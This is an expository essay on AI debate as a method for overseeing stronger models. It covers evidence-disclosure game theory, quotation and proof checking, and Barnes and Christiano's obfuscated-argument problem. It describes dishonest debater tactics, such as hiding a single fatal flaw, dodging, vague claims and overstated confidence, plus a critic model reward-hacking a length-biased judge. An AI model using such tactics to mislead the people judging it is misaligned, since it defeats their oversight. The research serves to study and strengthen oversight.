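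Lipman (2023) gives an example with two lawyers in *Hotelling Lectures*. The plaintiff's lawyer wants the judge to award large damages and the defence lawyer wants small ones. Only the defence has evidence, and it can disprove just one incorrect figure of the defence lawyer's choice. The plaintiff's lawyer names a figure, then the defence lawyer presents the evidence and names another. The judge accepts the plaintiff's figure unless the defence disproves it, in which case the judge accepts the defence's.

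Suppose the true damages are $50,000. If the plaintiff's lawyer claims $50,000, the defence cannot disprove it, and the judge awards that amount. If the lawyer claims $80,000, the defence disproves that figure, claims zero, and wins. The plaintiff's lawyer therefore tells the truth. Each side can secure at least what the true figure would give it, because the plaintiff can state that figure and the defence can disprove anything higher. This is enough for the minimax argument, even though nobody in the courtroom can prove the true figure.

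The order matters here too. Lipman notes that the judge could not do this if the lawyers spoke at the same time, since the defence would not know which figure to disprove. The result also depends on the plaintiff's lawyer foreseeing the refutation. If the plaintiff's lawyer lies anyway, the judge rejects the $80,000 figure and awards zero, which is also wrong. AI debaters that are still learning may often fail to foresee refutations. This does less harm when there are only two possible answers and one must be right, because disproving the false one establishes the other.

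Ben-Porath and Lipman say exactly how much evidence such procedures need: whenever two states call for different decisions, at least one party must be able to refute one of them when the other is true. Evidence refutes a state if nobody could have produced it in that state. Refutation in one direction is enough. Someone who plays the piano can prove it by playing, which meets the condition even though someone who can't play has no way to prove that they aren't pretending. The unseen coin that Irving and colleagues mention fails the condition, because nobody can refute either heads or tails.

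If the speakers' preferences are the same in every state, no procedure can guarantee the right outcome without this condition. Ben-Porath and Lipman also show that the condition is sufficient if the decision maker can impose large enough fines. Suppose a company can prove that its drug works if it does, but nobody can prove that it doesn't. The procedure has three steps:

1. The company says whether the drug works.
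2. The rival accepts the claim, which ends the matter, or challenges it.
3. After a challenge, the company can show its proof. The decision follows the company's original claim either way, but the company pays a large fine, plus a tiny extra one if it shows no proof. The rival wins a large reward if the company's claim was inconsistent with what it then showed or failed to show, and otherwise pays a large fine.

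A challenged company shows its proof if it has one, to avoid a tiny fine. The rival can therefore predict the result, so it challenges only false claims. The company expects this and tells the truth, so nobody pays a fine. The scheme still works if proof can be forged, as long as forging it costs more than the fine.

A developer who writes the debaters' rewards could easily impose such fines. But both sides lose when the rival challenges a true claim, so the payoffs are no longer zero-sum, and forgery still has to take effort or carry a penalty. If the company can produce a convincing fake with neither, it will do so whenever someone challenges it. The two lawyers have the same problem, because a defence lawyer who could fake a disproof would refute every figure, true or false, and the judge would always award zero. Refutation therefore works only if the judge, or some tool the judge trusts,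 can recognise a false refutation.

### What each kind of check certifies

The simplest tool for verifying what debaters say is software that checks quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two debaters argue about a story that they have read and the judge has not. They tag their quotations, and a program labels each tagged quotation as verified if the same string of words appears in the story and unverified if it doesn't. The program ignores untagged quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* covers that gap by instructing AI judges not to trust words that appear only in ordinary quotation marks.

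A verified label means only that the quoted words are in the text, not that they support the debater's point. Suppose a report says, "The drug helped every patient in the pilot study, but the full trial found no benefit." A debater can quote "The drug helped every patient" and the program will verify it. The opponent can then quote the rest of the sentence, and the program will verify that too. Checking quotations therefore rules out forged ones but still allows selective disclosure, which a rival can correct if it has room to reply.

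Checking quotations helps less when the debaters disagree about what a passage implies. Both may quote a character's words accurately but disagree about whether the character was lying. The debaters in the story experiment were also told to point out when an opponent offered no direct quotations. This makes it harder to argue without evidence, but it could hurt a debater whose correct answer has to be inferred from the story as a whole. The program compares quotations only with the text, so it can't detect errors in the text itself.

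That last problem is more serious outside fiction. The debaters in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) argue over whether a factual claim is true, and cite sources that the experimenters give them. Even with a citation, the judge still has to look up the source and decide whether it is reliable.

Another device, used in recursive debate protocols, is to narrow the dispute until a person can settle it by ruling on one small claim, as the judge does when Alice and Bob's argument about prime numbers comes down to a single number. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives an example without a rival, in which an organiser looks for conflicts in a conference schedule by checking randomly chosen requirements for speakers and rooms against fixed records. Suppose there are 200 requirements and the schedule breaks one. A single random check would find the conflict one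 time in 200, and the organiser would have to check 190 different requirements for a 95% chance of finding it. Someone who gets each check right 99% of the time would get through all 190 without a mistake only about 15% of the time. An opponent who knows where the conflict is can point to it, so the organiser needs only one check.

The ruling settles only the small claim. If a debate over whether a drug is safe ends with a correct ruling on one blood test, the judge still has to decide whether that test matters. People can be unreliable even on small claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

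Cross-examination alone can't guarantee that a debater's claims are true. Judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* could question either debater during the three rounds, but each answer is another statement to verify, and a debater making a false claim can answer every question as if it were true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* counts a question as evidence only if it leads to a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI answers. Requests for clarification don't count as evidence, though they can help the judge choose what to check next.

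Questioning produces a record of what a debater has said, which it cannot later deny. If two of its answers conflict, the judge can see that at least one is false without knowing anything about the subject. Cross-examination may work mainly because a liar finds it harder to stay consistent with each further question. Since a debater is a program, a developer can also put the same question to a second copy that has not seen the rest of the debate, much as police question suspects separately. Honest copies can agree by telling the truth, but dishonest ones need to arrive at the same lie, which copies trained together might learn to do.

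Formal proof checking is the strictest way to verify a debater's claim. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a debater cannot get a faulty proof past it by writing persuasively. Some calculations have quick tests that are almost as good. For example, Freivalds' test checks a claimed product of two large matrices by multiplying the matrices by a random vector instead of redoing the whole calculation. It catches a wrong product at least half the time, so ten independent tests will all miss a wrong product less than once in a thousand times.

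If software can check the whole claim, the judge doesn't need a second debater. But a proof assistant certifies only the formal theorem, which may not match the claim the debater made in ordinary language. For example, a debater might say that a program is safe and support this with a valid proof that it never gives a wrong answer, when the program never gives any answer. An opponent can point this out, and the judge then has to compare the theorem with the original claim, which may be much easier than following the proof.

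## What can a judge learn when a debate is too short to show all the evidence?

Even if everything the debaters say is true and checked, the judge may not have time to hear all the evidence. In the example with three drug trials, a judge who could see only one result from each side decided 38% of cases wrongly.

A better rule for reading the evidence removes those mistakes. Suppose the three trials are numbered and the company speaks first. The judge announces that once the company has shown a positive trial, the rival can win only by showing that the next trial was negative, with trial 1 following trial 3. If two trials were positive, the company can show the one that is followed by the other, and the rival can't show a negative result for the next trial. If only one was positive, the next trial was negative and the rival can show it. The judge still sees at most two results but now decides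 every case correctly, because a rival that doesn't show the next trial has in effect admitted that it was positive. The rule requires the judge to know how many trials there were, which a judge who could see everything did not need to know.

### Five trials, two results

With five trials, no rule of this kind is perfect. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study a listener who must choose between two outcomes. The right choice depends on five equally important facts, each favouring one side or the other. In the drug example, these facts are the results of five trials, and the drug deserves approval if at least three were positive. All 32 combinations of positive and negative results are equally likely. Both sides know all the results, neither can lie, and each can show only results that help it. The judge has time for two results in total.

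A judge who rejected every drug would be wrong in 16 of the 32 cases. Hearing one result from each side and simply counting them is hardly better, with 15 mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein work out the fewest mistakes possible under three procedures:

| Who speaks | Fewest mistakes in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| The company alone, showing two results | 4 |
| Both sides at once, showing one result each | 5 |
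| The company, then the rival, showing one result each | 3 |

A judge can do surprisingly well by hearing from the company alone. If the judge accepted any two positive results, the company would wrongly win all ten cases with exactly two positive trials. The best rule is to require positive results from two of trials 1 to 3, or from both trials 4 and 5. A company with three positive trials always has two in the same group, so it never loses unfairly. A company with only two positive trials wrongly wins in just four of the ten cases, when both are in the same group.

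Speaking at the same time is worse because each side has to guess what the other will show. Under one of the best rules, the five trials are arranged in a circle, and the rival wins only by showing a negative trial next to the one the company shows. If only trials 1 and 2 are positive, the rival needs trial 5 to answer trial 1 and trial 3 to answer trial 2. The rival doesn't know which one the company will show, so it guesses correctly half the time. Ten of the 32 cases depend on a guess like this, so the judge makes five mistakes on average.

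When the rival speaks second, it can see what it has to answer. This rule achieves the minimum of three mistakes:

| Positive trial the company shows | Negative trial the rival must show to win |
|---|---|
| Trial 1 | Trial 2 |
| Trial 2 | Trial 3 or trial 5 |
| Trial 3 | Trial 4 |
| Trial 4 | Trial 2 or trial 5 |
| Trial 5 | Trial 1 or trial 4 |

Suppose trials 2, 3 and 5 were positive. The company shows trial 2, the rival has no negative result from trial 3 or 5 to answer it with, and the judge correctly approves the drug. The rule fails if trials 1, 3 and 5 were positive instead. The rival can answer trial 1 with trial 2, and trial 3 or 5 with trial 4, so the judge rejects a drug that deserves approval. The judge also wrongly approves the drug in two cases, when only trials 1 and 2 were positive and when only trials 3 and 4 were.

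Under this rule, neither trial 1 nor trial 3 answers the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has such pairs. An optimal rule allows at most eight combinations of an argument and a winning reply, but five trials make ten pairs, so in at least two pairs neither trial answers the other. A reply's strength depends on the argument it answers, because it comes partly from what the judge would have concluded if the rival had not been able to give that reply. If each argument had a fixed strength instead, one trial in each pair should beat the other.

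People seem to expect listeners to reason somewhat like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine a debate about whether education was improving in most of the world's capitals. An opponent had shown that it was getting worse in Bangkok, and the students had time to cite only one city where it was improving. Half chose Manila, and no more than 21% chose any one of Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of a separate group of 62 students chose Brussels. Distance is irrelevant to the question, but a debater who answers Bangkok with Cairo may seem to have found no closer city where education was improving. The students were choosing what would persuade an audience, so their answers don't show whether real audiences decide more accurately by reasoning this way.

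A judge must also be able to explain the rule, and the one in the table is hard to put into words. With simpler rules, the judge can do better without the rival. Suppose three of the trials took place in Europe and two in Asia, and the rule can mention only the continents. When the two sides take turns, the best such rule requires the rival to answer with a trial from the same continent, and the judge makes seven mistakes. If the company speaks alone and must show two results from one continent, the judge makes only four.

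### Claiming more than there is time to prove

Under all these rules, the debaters can only show evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein note that the mistakes disappear if the company can instead name three trials it says were positive, and the rival wins only by showing that one of them was negative. The judge then looks at one result at most. As with the two lawyers in Lipman's example, the risk of refutation is enough to keep the company honest. The mistakes also disappear if both sides can only show evidence but the company may concede a trial that went against it.

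In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little a judge may need to read when debaters can make claims this way. One debater writes down the result of every step in a calculation, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation with about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify the disputed step, one for its claimed result and two for its inputs. This is why a judge can read so little in protocols that break claims into sub-claims, as long as the opponent can find the error.

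### Finding out who has more evidence

Sometimes no single fact is decisive, and the judge needs to know how much evidence each side has. Suppose a politician wants to know which of two economists can cite 32 historical cases and which can cite only eight, but has time to check just four from each. Heckett and Conitzer, who give this example, propose that the politician announce an irrelevant preference in advance, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with 32 cases is more likely to have enough that fit.

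For example, suppose each economist may cite only one case. Before the debate, the politician publishes a list of all possible cases in random order, and whoever cites the case highest on the list wins. Each of the 40 real cases is equally likely to be the highest, so the economist with 32 of them wins 80% of the time.

If each economist cites four cases, the politician can rank sets of four instead. An economist with 32 cases can form 35,960 such sets, while one with eight can form only 70. The economist with less evidence therefore wins about one time in 500, even though both cite the same number of cases.

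Neither economist needs to know what the other could cite. If they do know, Heckett and Conitzer's politician can do better still:

1. For each economist, the politician marks about one in 220 of all possible sets at random.
2. A marked set beats an unmarked one.
3. For every pair of marked sets, the politician tosses a coin in advance to decide which would win, and publishes the results.

The stronger economist, who has 32 cases, can make about 162 marked sets on average. The weaker economist can make none about 73% of the time, and rarely more than one or two. If the weaker economist has one marked set, about half of the stronger economist's sets beat it, and the stronger economist needs only one that does. The politician picks the wrong economist less than once in 28,000 debates.

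More generally, suppose the deserving side has r times as many options as the other side. If the debaters don't know each other's options, ranking keeps the error rate to at most 1/(1 + r), and Heckett and Conitzer construct cases in which no rule can get it below 1/(2r). If the debaters know each other's options, the error rate can fall faster than any fixed power of 1/r. Two copies of the same AI model that have read the same documents may come close to knowing each other's options, since each can work out much of what the other could say.

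These rules measure the amount of evidence, not its quality. An economist with eight careful studies would usually lose to one with 32 poor ones. The rules also work only if the politician can tell real cases from invented or repeated ones. If an AI debater could pass off rewordings of one argument as separate arguments, it would have as many arguments to choose from as it liked, whether or not it was right.

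When the evidence is less lopsided, finding a good rule can be very hard. Given a full description of a debate, a computer can quickly calculate how often any proposed rule would fail. But Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case.

The proof turns one of those puzzles into a debate. The puzzle is to set several variables to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, such as "x is true or y is false". The debate has a scenario for each variable x, in which debater 1 deserves to win and has two main moves, "x is true" and "x is false". An error-free rule has to make one of these moves unbeatable, which amounts to choosing a value for x. The debate also has a scenario for each condition, in which debater 2 deserves to win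 but can do so only by pointing to a variable whose chosen value satisfies the condition. Finding an error-free rule would therefore solve the puzzle.

### Which questions suit a short debate?

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a judge with no special rule. They describe the world as a long list of features, and the debaters take turns revealing true ones. The judge updates correctly on each feature but ignores that a debater chose it (selection neglect). Each debater tries to give an answer closer to the judge's final belief than its opponent's answer is.

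If the answer depends on no more features than one debater has time to reveal, both debaters do best by giving the right answer, because either could reveal all the relevant features alone. With one more relevant feature, this guarantee can fail, and for some questions the judge can end up as wrong as possible.

Three kinds of question cause trouble:

- *Unfair questions.* A bridge is safe only if all ten of its cables are sound, and the judge initially thinks each is as likely to be sound as not. In fact all ten are. If each debater has four turns, the honest one can show four sound cables while the other talks about something irrelevant. The judge is left thinking that there is only one chance in 64 that the bridge is safe. Had one cable been broken, an honest debater could have settled the matter in one turn.
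- *Unstable questions.* Ten switches control a lamp, and each one reverses it. The judge thinks each switch has a 1% chance of being on, but all of them are on. Each time a debater reveals another switch, the judge goes from being over 90% sure of one answer to being over 90% sure of the other. With four turns each, whoever speaks last can choose the verdict.
- *Questions with distractions.* A debater mentions that a patient died during a drug trial, and the opponent has to use a turn to explain that the patient was hit by a car. If an objection takes one turn to raise and three to answer, a dishonest debater can use up all the honest one's time.

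Debaters could settle the bridge question quickly if one were allowed to claim that all ten cables were sound and challenge the other to show a broken one. Kovařík and Carey leave such claims out of their model but consider them an especially promising addition.

Short debates work better when the pieces of evidence are independent and a few of them account for most of the total strength. The judge can then add up the strengths, measured by how much each piece changes the logarithm of the odds. Both debaters should start with their strongest points. Suppose the judge begins with even odds. The evidence for a claim has strengths of 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, and the evidence against it has strengths of 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. After three points from each side, the judge thinks the claim is 97% likely. Seeing all the evidence would raise that to 98%.

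But suppose one side has 32 points and the other has eight, all with a strength of 0.5. After four points from each side, the judge is still at 50%, although seeing all the evidence would make the judge more than 99.99% sure that the first side is right. This is the politician's problem again, and a judge who takes each point at face value cannot solve it.

Kovařík and Carey also prove a guarantee for questions that depend on infinitely many features, if each feature can matter only half as much as the one before. In this version, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. Their proof implies that the judge's error is at most 19% of the full range after ten rounds and 0.1% after 100.

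They also suggest a simple test. If the result changes a lot when the debaters swap places, the debate is probably not leading to the truth. For example, if the judge ends at 80% with one order and 30% with the other, optimal debaters could give any answer between the two, so the worst possible error is at least 25 percentage points. The test detects the problem in the lamp example but not in the bridge example, where the judge is badly wrong whoever speaks first.

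### Does the judge need to commit to a rule?

A judge who announces a rule might later want to break it. Glazer and Rubinstein, in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, check whether this would happen with their best rule for five trials. Suppose the company shows trial 1 and the rival answers with trial 3. The judge can infer that trial 2 was positive, which makes it 75% likely that the drug deserves approval. If the rival answers with trial 2 instead, the probability is only 20%. Under the rule, the judge approves the drug in the first case and rejects it in the second, as the judge would want to do anyway. They find that the judge would want to follow the rule in every case, so it is part of an equilibrium even if nothing forces the judge to follow it.

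However, in another equilibrium, the company shows its lowest-numbered positive trial and the rival shows the next negative one. The judge assumes that each side skipped only results that hurt it, and approves the drug if it knows of or infers at least as many positive results as negative ones. Everyone behaves rationally, but the judge makes seven mistakes instead of three. Announcing a rule in advance helps because the debaters then know which equilibrium to play. The economists likewise have to know about the seven-letter preference before they choose their examples.

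Similar results hold for a single speaker who only wants to persuade. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) describes three such models in which a listener who can commit to a rule does no better than one who cannot, provided the players reach the best equilibrium. Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, gives an example where commitment helps. The speaker proves some bad news only because the listener has promised a moderate response, even though the listener would prefer a harsher one after seeing the proof. The example requires that the strength of the speaker's preferences among three decisions vary with the facts, which is not true of an AI debater that cares only about winning.

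Formal protocols for AI debate specify how the judge should evaluate arguments, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes. Judges in experiments usually have more freedom. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to write and criticise solutions to maths problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI model supplies the reward.) A weaker model judged whether the final answer was correct. That goal is clear, but it doesn't settle how much an argument should count or what to infer from a missing reply.

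The judge model stayed the same throughout training, which is a kind of commitment because debaters can learn how it responds. But nobody had designed its responses to bring out evidence, and it favored long arguments. In early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer arguments and soon won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept critics from explaining some points clearly. A short debate can therefore protect a weak judge from being swayed by length while leaving out evidence it needs. Allowing a reply can also help. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, letting the solver reply to the critic compensated for the judge's lower ability.

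A developer could instead give the judge a simple rule, such as treating any unanswered objection as conceded. The judge could then learn from a debater's silence, as in the drug example. But a dishonest debater could raise more objections than its opponent had room to answer, so the developer would also have to limit the number of objections. The judge would still have to work out whether each reply answered the objection.

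## What if the honest debater cannot find the flaw in a false argument?

A rival can correct a misleading argument only if it knows what is wrong with the argument. The theorems on full revelation assume that the rival knows this and can prove it. Some economists have relaxed this assumption by studying advocates who may lack evidence. But in AI debate, a debater may have every relevant fact and still be unable to work out which step of a false argument is wrong.

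### When silence proves little

*The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) studies an arbitrator who decides how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. Each side can prove what it reveals but not how much it knows. The unravelling argument therefore "has no force", as in the case where some salesmen had no certificate. The arbitrator's rule must depend on how well informed each side is likely to be.

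Suppose the plaintiff's injury is equally likely to be real or invented. A plaintiff with a real injury can prove it 90% of the time, while a defendant can expose an invented one only half the time. If neither side proves anything, the chance that the injury is real is only one in six, because a plaintiff with a real injury would probably have proved it. The burden of proof therefore falls on the better-informed side, here the plaintiff. An arbitrator who doesn't know those two percentages can't tell which side that is.

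Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, prove that a single sender never reveals everything in equilibrium if the receiver cannot tell whether the sender is informed. Their example is Alberto Gonzales, the US attorney general, who told senators 64 times in a four-hour hearing in 2007 that he could not recall the answer. The senators could not check what he remembered. The paper also gives conditions under which a receiver should choose the better-informed of two senders, however much that sender's interests differ from the receiver's.

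A rival helps, but it can also make each side more willing to stay silent. Suppose a drug's chance of working is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and the company wants the regulator's estimate to be as high as possible. The company learns the true figure half the time, and can then show it or claim ignorance. Without a rival, it shows any figure above 41%. If a rival wants the estimate to be low and also learns the figure half the time, the company shows only figures above 50%, because when both sides are silent, the regulator must consider that the rival may be hiding good news. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* proves that two opposed senders who may hold the same evidence always disclose less individually than each would alone. The regulator in this example still learns more overall, because the rival reveals the low figures that the company hides.

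If showing evidence is costly, adding a rival can leave the decision maker worse off. In an example from the same paper, the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no. An expert has a 24% chance of finding conclusive evidence and a 56% chance of finding partial evidence, which would move the probability of "yes" to 70% or 30%. The expert wants the decision maker to believe "yes", and showing evidence costs the expert as much as a 36-percentage-point increase in that belief is worth.

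When the expert is alone, the decision maker's belief in "yes" is 31% if the expert stays silent and 70% if the expert shows favourable partial evidence. That gain of 39 points is worth the cost of showing it. If an opposed expert is also looking for evidence and shows whatever favours "no", the gain is smaller. The first expert, who has reason to think the answer is "yes", expects the opponent to find little, and the opponent's silence would raise the decision maker's belief to about 38% on average even if the first expert said nothing. Showing the evidence then gains only 32 points, which isn't worth the cost. In equilibrium, both experts withhold their partial evidence, and the decision maker's average squared error is 0.19, slightly worse than the 0.1864 with one expert, although adding an opponent was supposed to help. If hiding evidence costs money instead, for instance because of fines,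 each side discloses more when it has a rival.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, find a similar problem when gathering evidence takes money or effort. An expert who doesn't investigate loses out only if the investigation would have produced favourable evidence. In that case, other experts' evidence will tend to correct the decision maker's belief anyway, so each expert has less reason to investigate. A decision maker may therefore do better with one biased expert than with two, even if the two disagree.

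Dewatripont and Tirole reached a more favourable conclusion about opposed advocates, but they assumed the principal could commit to paying the advocates according to the decision. An AI developer can also commit to rewarding debaters according to the decision, but no reward can make a debater find a flaw it isn't able to find.

### How obfuscated arguments emerged

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate using people instead of AI systems. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes the goal as getting correct and helpful answers from experts when the people evaluating the answers are not experts. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on the later work.

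The questions were physics puzzles that confuse most people but have clear answers. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the team introduced a screening test. Judges had to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, which selected people who could follow an argument but still needed the debaters' help.

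Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the team changed the rules to stop them:

| Dishonest tactic | New rule |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering away from weak points | Debaters state separate claims and objections, and each round narrows the debate to one of them |
| Making true claims that are misleading together | The debate can turn to whether the claims support the answer |
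| Speaking vaguely and choosing a meaning later | The opponent can question a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that statement |
| Returning to the same question indefinitely | A debater pays a small part of its score to choose what to debate next |
| Overstating confidence | Scores depend on the accuracy of the debaters' stated probabilities |

The last rule is needed because rewarding wins alone encourages exaggeration. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and one debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%. The second debater will look more accurate whenever the claim turns out to be true, and so will win 98% of the time. A scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes gives the honest debater the higher score on average.

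None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied, and they had no solution to this problem.

Researchers had already known for several years that debate might fail when the best play requires too much computation. Barnes and Christiano found that people could create such situations in ordinary language, in ways that were hard to tell from honest argument. But their evidence consists of worked examples, and they don't report how often the tactic fooled judges. No one had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The tactic was also less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has easier tricks.

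Later researchers have still taken the problem seriously. Buhl and colleagues call it the main way debate could fail to reach the answer that a full examination of the argument would give, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes finding ways around it as an active area of research.

### One false step in a hundred

Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false answer with an argument of 100 steps. One step is false, and the conclusion depends on every step. The judge has time to check only one. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong because it solved the problem another way, but every step looks equally plausible to it. It can only pick a step at random for the judge to check, and 99 times out of 100 the judge will find that the step is correct.

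If 30 of the steps were false, checking ten at random would expose at least one false step about 98% of the time, compared with 10% if only one were false. Barnes and Christiano therefore think judges can still trust arguments that are short enough to search, or that only many errors could overturn.

The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is either. Barnes and Christiano show this with a recipe from formal logic. To argue for a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and then asserts two things:

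1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these would prove F, so one of them must be false. The second is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false, but neither debater knows whether A is true. The dishonest debater can then defend each assertion in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. The number of steps doubles with every round, but exactly one is still false. After seven rounds there are 128 steps, and each has less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

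In an ordinary debate, the sub-claims also have to sound relevant. The debater looks for a sub-claim that an honest person might make, and that is probably true if the debater's answer is right but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After doing this enough times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected several useful false sub-claims that the opponent cannot identify.

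Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. It does, and a fast test shows this without finding them. The honest debater presents the test result and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and none between X and RSA-2048.

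The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if it could always tell which, it could repeatedly narrow the range until it found a factor, and factoring a number this large takes vastly more computation than running the test. If the honest debater says only that there must be an error somewhere but it doesn't know where, the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable.

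Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so failing to find an error in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. They could see no comparable difference in the physics arguments. They also note that people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

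### Having the data without the proof

The minimax argument assumes that an advocate can show the judge evidence that leads to the right decision. In the RSA example, nothing is hidden and both debaters can see all 617 digits, but the honest debater lacks the computing power to turn those digits into a refutation.

Suppose the judge accepts any argument unless the opponent identifies a false step. Against the false argument with 100 steps, the honest debater can then secure the right verdict only 1% of the time. The rest of the minimax argument is still valid, but it now guarantees the honest debater only that 1% chance instead of certain victory. The payoffs are still exactly opposed, and training the debaters closer to equilibrium makes matters worse, because it rewards them for learning to obfuscate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues,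 2025) suggests that training is likely to lead to obfuscation in some settings, since human debaters arrived at the tactic without being told to use it. Irving and colleagues' central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, is false for these arguments, because the liar only has to pick a number X while the opponent has to factor RSA-2048.

Models of disclosure usually assume that an advocate can prove whatever it knows, because it can simply show its evidence. Lipman points out that with a single seller, unravelling requires very little variety of evidence, as long as the seller can always prove exactly what is true. A debater that knows the right answer but can't prove it looks to the judge much like one that knows nothing.

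Failing to find the flaw in an argument is a different problem from withheld evidence. If a drug company hides a failed trial, the result is still in a file somewhere, and a rival that has the file can produce it in one turn. With an obfuscated argument, there is no file showing where the flaw is. A second honest opponent with the same abilities could only guess at another step, which the judge would then have to check. Extra turns also help less. In Kovařík and Carey's example of the bridge with ten cables, the honest debater could have proved its case with a few more turns, whereas one facing an obfuscated argument might need as many turns as the argument has steps.

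The PSPACE theorem avoided the problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob could always tell which of Alice's prime counts was wrong. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters have limited power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify. They had hoped that debaters could establish a conclusion by exploring a small part of an argument far too long for anyone to write out.

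*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes how much more debaters have to write when the opponent can't find the flaw. Suppose an AI system reaches an answer in 1,000 steps that people can't follow, but each step can be expanded into 1,000 that they can. A full version for human readers would have a million steps. If the opponent knows which original step is wrong, it can ask to see only that one expanded, and the debaters write out just 2,000 steps. Otherwise, it has to ask for every step to be expanded, so the debate saves no work.

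AI systems may often know more than they can prove, because they learn partly by finding patterns in large amounts of data. A chess grandmaster, too, may see at a glance that a position is lost without being able to list every line of play that shows it. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could prove to that level of confidence in steps a layperson could check.

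### Should a debater lose if it cannot defend every step?

One response is to put the burden of proof on whoever makes the argument. If a debater offers 100 steps and can't show that every one is right, it loses. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) finds that an arbitrator does strictly better by hearing two opposed parties than by investigating alone, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties are. The reason is that a well-placed burden of proof lets the arbitrator learn from contests that seem inconclusive.

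In AI debate, however, this rule would also defeat many honest arguments. A true answer may need a long argument in which a single error would be fatal. A dishonest opponent can say that there must be an error somewhere, just as an honest opponent would say about an obfuscated argument. Checking a few steps doesn't help the judge much. Suppose the judge thinks a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step. After checking 50 steps and finding no error, the judge should still be only 67% sure that it is sound.

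Proving every step also demands more certainty than honest debaters usually have. If a debater is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps, it can be only 37% sure that all of them are right, even if it has other good reasons to believe the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano met this problem when they wrote out honest arguments for their physics puzzles. One argument contained around 30 claims when they had expanded less than half of it. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the most basic claims, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable. In an argument about icebergs, the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had examined one of the claims, because the debater hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations were available to support it.

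The judge could instead look for signs of obfuscation. Obfuscated arguments tend to be long and to depend on every step, and they don't reflect how the debater reached its answer. But honest arguments can have the same features, since an expert who relied on intuition has to replace it with steps a layperson can follow. The honest debater could also try to start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. It may think so because, having worked on many similar problems, it finds the opponent's approach needlessly messy, which may be a good reason but is hard to prove to a judge.

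The judge could assess an argument much better if it knew how often debaters find errors in arguments of that kind. Shin's arbitrator needs the same information about the plaintiff and defendant. Suppose the judge again starts at even odds. If opponents find 90% of fatal errors, an opponent's failure to find one should make the judge 91% sure that the argument is sound. If they find only 1%, the judge should barely move from 50%. Barnes and Christiano say that obfuscation is a problem only when the honest debater can't convince the judge that an opponent should have been able to find a flaw if there were one.

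This may be possible for some subjects. A comment published with *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an obfuscated argument has to spread the doubt over many steps, and suggests that this may often be recognisably difficult. Spreading the doubt is easy with prime factors, because a long search gives no hint of where a factor is until it finds one. On many other questions, an opponent that spends more effort will make gradual progress, and the judge can see whether the answer changes.

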